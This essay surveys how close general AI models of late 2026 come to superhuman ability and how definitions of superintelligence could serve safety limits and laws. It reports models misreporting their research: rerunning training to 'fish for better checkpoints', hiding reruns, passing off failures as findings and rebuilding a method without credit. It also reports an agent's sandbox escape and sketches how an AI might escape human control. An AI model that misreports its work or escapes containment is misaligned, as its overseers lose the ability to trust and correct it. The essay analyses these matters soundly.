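Language models already use a type of network that can learn a specialist skill. DeepMind's chess transformer has the same basic design, and it reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead after training only on chess. It has 270 million parameters, about one two-thousandth as many as Nemotron-3-Ultra, so a general model of that size would have room for this ability if its developer thought the training worthwhile. We don't yet know whether adding it would harm the model's other abilities, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could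 answer that.

A general model could be superhuman at chess and still be much weaker than Stockfish, so the engines' lead shows only that general models are not the best way to play chess. The language models in these tests were also far weaker than the best human players, which is a more serious problem for a general superhuman model.

### Protein structure, weather and driving

There is less evidence for protein structure, weather forecasting and driving. Specialists are the established systems in all three, but it is hard to find matched contests between them and general models like those in programming.

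Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of why specialisation wins. AlphaFold made dramatic progress thanks to training and design choices made specifically for proteins. But its only serious rivals at the time were other protein specialists, since no general model could have competed. Its success therefore shows that a specialist can be extremely good, but not that a general model with a similar amount of protein data would be worse.

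Even so, specialists will probably keep their lead for some time. AlphaFold has to output a precise position for every atom, and a weather model has to output millions of numbers for points around the globe. Writing these out as text, one token at a time, would be slow and wasteful. A car may have to brake within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits inside it, whereas OpenAI's system took about three hours to solve one of the AtCoder problems.

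### General models that use or build specialists

A general model doesn't have to do everything itself. It can call a specialist when it needs one, as a chatbot with access to Stockfish does, and the combined system may then be nearly as good as the specialist. How nearly depends on whether the model recognises when to ask. If it calls the specialist in a share *r* of the relevant cases, the specialist is right with probability *q*, and the model alone is right with probability *g*, the system's accuracy is

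*rq* + (1 − *r*)*g*.

With *r* = 0.95, *q* = 0.98 and *g* = 0.4, this is about 95%, three percentage points lower than for the specialist alone.

General models already build small specialists. o3 writes simple programs to check its answers, each used for one problem and then discarded. The Nvidia system at the 2026 IOI also wrote test generators and scoring scripts for each problem. General models can also help train specialists. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1.2 million worked solutions, and training on them raised Nemotron-3-Nano's score on the 2025 problems from 130 to 280 points, although people designed and ran the process.

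This makes the phrase "a single model" harder to apply. The engineers who built Deep Blue were not better at chess than Kasparov, and most people would sooner call them superhuman engineers than superhuman chess players. Similarly, a model does not itself become good at chess by downloading Stockfish, which shows very little, or by writing a superhuman engine from scratch, which shows an impressive ability to program.

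A fair test could let a model use any tool it builds during the test, count the building time toward its time limit, and ban specialist systems made by other people unless the human competitors can use them too. Under these rules, a model might be superhuman at a chess match scheduled for next week but not at one that starts in five minutes. How the test is set up doesn't matter to a customer who just wants good chess moves.

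### Which features of a domain predict the winner

| Domain | Overlap with text and code | Required output | Time available | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | large | a program | hours | general models, or specialists made from them |
| Olympiad mathematics | large | a proof | hours | general models |
| Chess | small | a move | seconds or minutes | specialists |
| Protein structure | small | positions of atoms | usually hours or more | specialists |
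| Weather forecasting | small | numbers on a grid | hours | specialists |
| Driving | partial | steering and braking | fractions of a second | specialists |

A domain's overlap with text and code seems to be the best predictor of whether a general model can beat specialists in it. The overlap determines how much the model can learn about that domain from its training in others, which *s* measures in the budget formula. The time available for an answer also matters, but it doesn't explain why specialists lead at protein structure, since biologists can usually wait.

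The type of data matters less than it might seem. Chess moves are easy to write as text, but a general model still plays badly if text about other subjects teaches it little about chess. Having a reliable grader also doesn't predict whether a general model or a specialist will win, because a grader can help train either one. The rules of chess provide a perfect grader, and much of programming has one too, yet specialists lead in chess and general models lead in programming.

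Six domains are too few to establish a rule, and the table partly reflects what developers chose to work on. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and hardly any to make them better at chess. If one of them trained its general model on a lot of chess, the chess result might soon change.

Companies may keep using specialist models because they cost less, even where general models are more capable. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At that rate, a general model that costs ten times as much as a specialist would reach the specialist's current price in 11 to 17 months. But better chips and software would make the specialist cheaper too. A company would probably still prefer the specialist if it makes the same kind of decision a million times a day,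 but not if it has a thousand different jobs to do once each.

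## How close the strongest models of late 2026 come

No public model is superhuman at every task, even counting only tasks done at a computer. The strongest general models have solved open problems that the world's best mathematicians could not, but they still do worse than an ordinary employee on tasks that call for judgment. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Domain | People or standard in the comparison | Latest result |
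|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics and theoretical computer science | specialists who had worked on the same problems | AI ahead on many famous problems |
| Contest programming | the best contestants | AI ahead |
| Changes to real software projects | what a project's maintainer would merge | best score 49.1% |
| Long software tasks | people who did tasks of the same kind | AI can finish tasks that take people about a working week |
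| Work at a research organisation | the standard for its employees | 65% of requirements met |
| Designing tests of AI | what professional evaluators find useful | no useful designs |
| Inventing a training method | the authors of one recent paper | at most 15% of their method's gain |
| Learning a board game by playing it | human players | almost as much improvement |
| Everyday reading and writing | a well-educated adult | full marks in 2025 |
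| Forecasting, persuasion and physical work | trained people | not covered by these tests |

These results come from several different models, so the table as a whole overstates what any one of them can do. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on the software version, though, by 167 to 164.

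### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Open problems are a convenient test of superhuman ability, because the best human experts have already tried them.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof doesn't provide an understanding of turbulence. That would have required solving the equations themselves, which Planet Musings, a collection of physics blogs, recalls early rumours saying OpenAI had done.

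Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The result is superhuman if the agents count as one system. It doesn't show what a single copy of the model could do in an afternoon.

It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force and was produced with a great deal of help from AI. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The strongest human competitor in mathematics is now probably a mathematician working with an AI model, and a proof of a famous old problem is little evidence about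 whether a model alone would beat that pair.

An AI-generated proof from OpenAI settles how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers) must grow with their size. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) that the proof puts the true value at exactly 9/4. For matrices with a million rows, the drop from 2.37 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about five, ignoring constant factors. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, but the proof also rules out anything below 9/4, so neither people nor machines can lower it further.

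Individual successes can mislead because companies choose which ones to announce. In August 2026, OpenAI presented new results on ten problems whose main question, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed would have cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this as the cost of each problem and points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Understanding AI guessed at the time that the success rate was at most 1–5%. AI systems had by then solved 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, mostly the less interesting ones.

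The autumn results suggest that guess is out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. That is an annual rate 16 times the previous record of four in one year. A ranking by mentions is much better evidence than a list of announcements, because it includes problems that AI tried and failed to solve.

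A count of solved problems can overstate recent progress. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only recorded solutions that were already years old. Famous problems are less likely to have forgotten solutions.

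The mathematical record supports the claim that models are better than the best humans at many open problems that people have posed. It doesn't show whether models can choose which problems are worth posing, and they do badly at that kind of choice in other fields.

### Software

General models already beat the best people at programming contests, but contest problems are short and self-contained. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The test doesn't directly compare models with professional programmers, whose changes maintainers also sometimes reject, but a model whose changes often need rework is hard to describe as superhuman at maintaining software.

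METR's time horizons compare models with people more directly. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the series with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

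That is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record then was about five hours. A 40-hour working week is three doublings above that, which would take about 11 months at 3.6 months each, so the two figures are consistent.

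The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks have few attempts and others have only an estimated time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

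A long time horizon also doesn't imply superhuman performance. A one-week horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a week. AI is faster than people, and a model that succeeds may finish such a task in an hour, but AI is often less reliable.

### Paid work and judgment

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report on Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Evaluators graded the output by the criteria they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

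A score of 65% was still a failure on every task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into a chart that the chart no longer communicated anything.

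The score understates progress slightly, because Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. Newer models haven't changed the overall verdict. None of the six models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the employee standard. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of paid work, and its tasks lean towards those that AI companies care about. Models may do worse in occupations less familiar to their developers.

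METR found a similar weakness when it had models design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic grader, so developers have trouble applying reinforcement learning. But the staff's judgments of usefulness also depended on their own taste, and they might have rejected a good test because it looked unfamiliar.

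In long independent research projects too, agents are better at carrying out a plan than at judging it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most existing benchmarks for covering only narrow tasks with checkable answers, a problem this design avoids. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may be hard to impress on a question they have spent months answering.

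### Inventing methods for AI research

AI research matters more than most of the other domains because supporters of recursive improvement expect progress in it to lead to progress in the rest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by Epoch AI, which asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The human benchmark was SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, introduced in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

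Let *b* be the score of a strong existing method, *h* the score of the human invention and *m* the score of the model's invention. The result is

share of the human gain = (*m* − *b*)/(*h* − *b*).

A score of 0 means no improvement on what already existed, and 1 means matching the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.35 on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and at equal training times it scored 0.15. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

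Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left the reruns out. If people have to check every claim, AI models doing research save them much less time than the amount of output suggests.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task. The models struggled to execute carefully as well as to come up with the idea, which somewhat complicates the view that AI is excellent at engineering and lacks only taste.

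These results cover only one method, which its human authors presumably published because it worked. Most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The test shows that models fell short of a successful piece of research, which is the relevant standard for "superhuman", but not how they compare with a typical researcher. Owen and Bye stress that models are doing far better than they would have a year earlier.

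### Learning, writing and physical work

Models have recently become better at learning on the job. Epoch AI tests this by having them play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times and measuring how much they improve. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially, almost as much as human players do.

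This is probably the most important change in the profile since the summer, because critics such as Kelly regard the lack of continual learning as a basic defect. But a model could improve over ten games and still be unable to learn over a year in a job. A new employee has to remember what a client said in March and stop making a mistake that a colleague pointed out last week.

Models match people at ordinary writing. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the scale used by *A Definition of AGI*, which covers comprehension, usage and well-organised prose. The scale compares models with a well-educated adult, so it doesn't measure how they compare with the best novelists or essayists. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment show that fluent prose can be bad reporting.

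None of these tests covers physical work. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure only mental abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the psychological theory behind that test includes several such physical abilities, among them sensing movement and coordinating muscles. A model could therefore get full marks without being able to do a simple physical task such as tying a shoelace. Anyone who counts physical work among the tasks needs separate evidence from robots doing unfamiliar jobs in places their makers haven't prepared.

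### Forecasting and persuasion

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. The prediction is worth recording because both skills would give an AI system considerable influence, and neither has much to do with how quickly someone can write a proof. The tests by METR and Epoch AI don't measure either skill, so the gains they show in mathematics and software neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

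Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people, so showing that a model beats members of the public at guessing election results is not enough to test it. A fair forecasting test would give experienced forecasters and a model the same questions, news sources and time. The questions should be about future events, because past events may appear in the model's training data. For persuasion, researchers should compare the model with people who persuade for a living, and measure what the audience later does as well as what it says straight after the conversation.

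Even if the results clearly supported Narayanan and Kapoor, they would be ambiguous, because there may be little room to forecast better than trained people do. To tell whether the models were weak or the task left little room for improvement, researchers would need questions on which some forecasters consistently do better than others, because skill makes a difference on those questions.

### The ten-domain score from 2025

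The best-known attempt to sum up a model's whole profile is the "AGI score" in *A Definition of AGI*, whose 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper divides human thinking into ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and adapts its tasks from those psychologists use to test people. A score of 100% means that the model matches a well-educated adult.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
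|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but three domains didn't change. Storing memories means keeping new information after a session ends, such as a user's preferences or the plot of a story. Retrieval includes not making things up.

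Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still earn nine points for its speed, even though speed can't make up for never learning anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* partly addresses this by averaging the results of many combining rules, some of which penalize weak domains severely. This reduces GPT-5's score to about 24%, because GPT-5 has one domain at zero, and the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and every stricter rule therefore give it a total of zero. With the exponent at *p* = 0.5, halfway between the plain average and the geometric mean, GPT-5 would score about 49%.

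The bigger problem with using the score to measure superhuman ability is that it is capped at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would both get the maximum of 10% for mathematics. A model with a perfect score would be generally human-level, but might not be superhuman at anything.

The scores are also old. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, relies on the original table. Today's models would almost certainly score higher. The zero for storing memories is especially worth retesting because some models now improve with practice.

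Without a current score, people have argued about AGI mostly by assertion. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" in response to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticises Huang for not defining the term and Marcus for moving to requirements that look more like superintelligence.

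The "Levels of AGI" grid sets a stricter standard than Forrester's title. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rated models as Emerging and not yet Competent, the level of the median skilled adult. Models have since passed that level easily in mathematics and probably in much of programming, but Epoch AI's results suggest they had not reached it across ordinary professional work.

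### Are the weak domains catching up?

Models are improving in their weak domains but may be improving faster in their strong ones, which would widen the gap. For example, if the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months in software and every 7.2 months in open-ended work, then after a year it will have grown about tenfold in software and threefold in open-ended work. The ratio between the two will have more than tripled, even though the model is much better at open-ended work.

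Data from inside AI companies suggest that extrapolations from benchmark scores overstate the length of tasks that models can handle. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from these scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

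He is criticizing the extrapolation from index scores, which differs somewhat from METR's direct measurements. Internal figures also depend on which jobs employees give a model. If they habitually keep the long and messy ones for themselves, the data will understate what the model could do. Still, a factor of more than 30 is too large for habit alone to explain, and it agrees with what METR and Epoch AI found about judgment.

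Other evidence suggests that models are catching up. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, which failed all of the tasks. By October, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. The two exercises used different tasks and probably different grading, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress. Models' ability to learn from practice rose from almost nothing to nearly human level over a few months of model releases.

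The strongest models of late 2026 meet the standard of a competent employee on a steadily growing range of tasks, which already includes simple chart-making. Nearly all of the clear gains of 2026 toward the level of the world's best humans came in mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A general superhuman model has to surpass the best humans in every domain, and there is hardly any evidence yet of models approaching that level in domains without an automatic grader.

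### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects this to change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

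They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which they define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. This is close to a general-purpose superhuman model, but they also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which would leave out plumbing and nursing.

Their main evidence is METR's 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on an internal index of benchmark scores, up from about 15. METR put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, the speedup due to AI is

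1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

which agrees with the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. They then applied several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that workers report from using AI | mid-2028 |
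| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last row is the median, which moves later if the model also has to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because most of them start from the same recent acceleration. If that acceleration turns out to be smaller or temporary, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

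There are good reasons to doubt its size. METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the benchmark questions were. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the speedup due to AI would be anywhere from 1.08 to 2.5, and at the low end there would be little to extrapolate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay thinks the public data fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more convinced, and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop research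 from speeding up further.

The forecast also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. They took METR's report as a reason to revise the model, but someone who trusted the model more could reasonably conclude that the true speedup was probably towards the lower end of METR's range.

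The strongest sceptical argument is that research at Anthropic has sped up, but that this does not bring general superhuman ability close. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments that people have chosen, even if it cannot choose them well itself. That would explain why METR found that the pace had nearly doubled in the same season that Epoch AI found models unable to match one human invention. It also fits Naam's internal data. On this view, the speedup will level off once engineering is no longer the main constraint on research. Even an AI that was excellent at research would need a way to measure success at negotiation or teaching before it could train a model to surpass people in those areas.

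The track records don't clearly favour either side. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. Their earlier forecast was therefore too fast, though not by much for such an aggressive one, while Cotra's forecast was too slow. FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. That conflicts with the AI Futures Project's forecast less than it seems, since another company could cross such a threshold first, and a company could cross one some time before reporting it.

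Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its test of AI research, which would help decide between the two readings. If the sceptics are right, new models will keep getting better at engineering but fail to match human methods they haven't seen. If a model matches several such methods in 2027, and reports its results honestly enough that people don't have to redo the work, the sceptical reading will lose its main support. Support for the forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks would still require similar results in fields where no computer can grade the work.

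## Is the definition firm enough for safety limits and laws?

A forecaster who predicts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks can wait to see whether people agree that it has arrived, but legislators have to decide in advance which models a rule covers. The general idea of superhuman AI is too loose for that, mainly because a model with uneven abilities could be very dangerous without meeting it. But the main arguments about catastrophe depend on a few particular abilities rather than superiority in every domain, and a rule about those abilities can be much more definite, as long as someone can measure them.

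### Which abilities could cause a catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes the danger in broad terms. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is about AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to handling social situations. It predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

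Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower threshold in their book. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they define superhuman AI as "clearly overall better than the smartest individual humans" at solving problems and working out what is true, though the best humans may still win at a few tasks. They define superintelligence as AI so far ahead that no person or group could compete with it in any practically important domain, which they consider "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

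To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to get out of the computers it is supposed to stay on, obtain money and help, anticipate its opponents' moves and eventually develop technology that makes it independent of people. That takes skill at hacking, persuasion, planning and research. Literary translation would hardly matter, and the AI could pay people to do physical work it was bad at.

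Even this list may be too long, because an AI that was excellent only at AI research might be able to build a successor with the missing abilities if it had enough computers. Many copies working together might also do things that no single copy could. The danger depends partly on how many copies are running and how good everyone else's defences are, and no test of a single model can establish either.

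As a small example, Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The best public models that autumn still fell short of the standard for an ordinary employee.

An AI's weak judgment might still protect people for a while. Escaping a sandbox is a fairly short task with obvious success, but outmanoeuvring several governments for months would be more like the long, open-ended projects in which current agents make basic mistakes. To do that, an AI would probably need decent judgment as well as the four abilities, though it wouldn't need to be superhuman at everything people do.

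Some kinds of catastrophic misuse require only one strong ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The evaluators then measure

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

If 5% of novices succeeded alone and 25% succeeded with the model, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. That uplift would be alarming even if the model were worse than every expert in the field, because the model could give many people some of an expert's ability. "Superhuman" is the wrong threshold for this risk, since a model could become dangerous well before reaching it.

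### Aguirre's scale and the case for tools

Aguirre considers "human level" a poor threshold, partly because people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work. But he thinks people still need names for the stages that matter to society, so he proposes a scale in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*

| Type of general-purpose AI | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Human-competitive | perform tasks at an average human level, and sometimes better |
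| Expert-competitive | perform most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy |
| Full AGI | perform roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, autonomously |
| Superintelligence | far surpass people in all domains, including groups of experts |

Aguirre also calls full AGI "super-human" general-purpose AI. He points out that no person has this kind of intelligence and compares it to a large group of top experts combined. When he drew up the scale, he thought OpenAI's o3, with tools, might be expert-competitive in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

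He proposes preventing companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and having them build tools instead. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot that just answers questions is general but takes no action. By this reasoning, the danger comes from having all three properties at once, so a system's lowest score on the three matters most.

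A definition based on separate properties is better than a single scale of intelligence, because a regulator can examine each property. Autonomy is the hardest to assess, because the same weights can be a tool in one product and an autonomous agent in another. A rule would have to cover how people use a model as well as how companies train it, and it would do little to stop someone who had stolen the weights. Aguirre's definition of tool AI also includes "guaranteed control", which developers can't yet promise for capable agents.

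### Where proposed limits put the line

Three recent proposals call for direct limits on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. OpenAI proposed its limits on 30 November 2026.

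To test all three, suppose a jagged model beats the best humans in ten domains, including hacking, persuasion and AI research, but is worse than an ordinary professional at teaching and literary translation.

| Proposal or definition | What determines whether it applies | Does it cover the jagged model? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's full AGI | ability at roughly all intellectual tasks | no |
| Statement on Superintelligence | superiority at "essentially all cognitive tasks" | probably not |
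| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | yes, if its strengths match the listed traits |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | how far AI exceeds people | unclear until someone chooses a measure |
| A limit on hacking ability | one ability | yes, if it hacks well enough |

The Statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The jagged model does so in 10 of 12 domains, or 83%, which most people wouldn't call essentially all. Dividing its strong domains more finely would raise the share. As it stands, the prohibition might not cover the model, even though its two weaknesses don't make it any safer.

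The Statement is a public appeal, so a loose definition does it little harm. A law with the same wording would have the further problem of prohibiting development based on what the finished system can do, which a company can't be sure of until it has trained the model.

The Act deals with this problem by also outlawing systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Act would need its own definition of superintelligence in any case, because the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.

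The main criticism of the precursor approach is that it covers too much. A November 2026 article in the magazine Reason argues that the Act would "criminalize today's AI". Any list of warning signs runs this risk, because traits that appear early enough to give warning may also appear in products that millions of people already use. "Can write software without supervision", for example, would describe ordinary coding agents. Supporters of a ban could reply that if today's models already show the warning signs, the law should cover them. That would be a disagreement about how much risk to accept, which a better definition can't resolve. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, which would target an activity rather than a level of intelligence.

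In 2023, before OpenAI's position changed, its *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but not similar standards for "technology far below this bar". That assumed a single bar, and it is hard to say whether the jagged model is above or below it.

OpenAI's new proposal calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for limiting even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI also argues that cautious companies will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules.

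Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called it a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the second principle could stop a company that failed to show adequate safeguards, although someone would first have to decide what counts as adequate.

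"Relative to people" creates another difficulty. OpenAI says the limits could loosen as human abilities grow, and it matters a great deal whether those include what people can do with AI's help. Suppose AI may be *m* points ahead of people on some scale, and each permitted model raises people's own level by a share *r* of that lead. If people start at level *H*, the limit after *n* rounds is

*H* + *m* + *nrm*.

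With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, the limit rises by 10 points every round indefinitely. Measuring people without AI assistance would prevent this, much as Genewein and colleagues restrict their hypothetical experts to 2010 technology.

### Pretraining loss as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring models by pretraining loss, or perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models and, together with other measurements, to set shared safety limits. They would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

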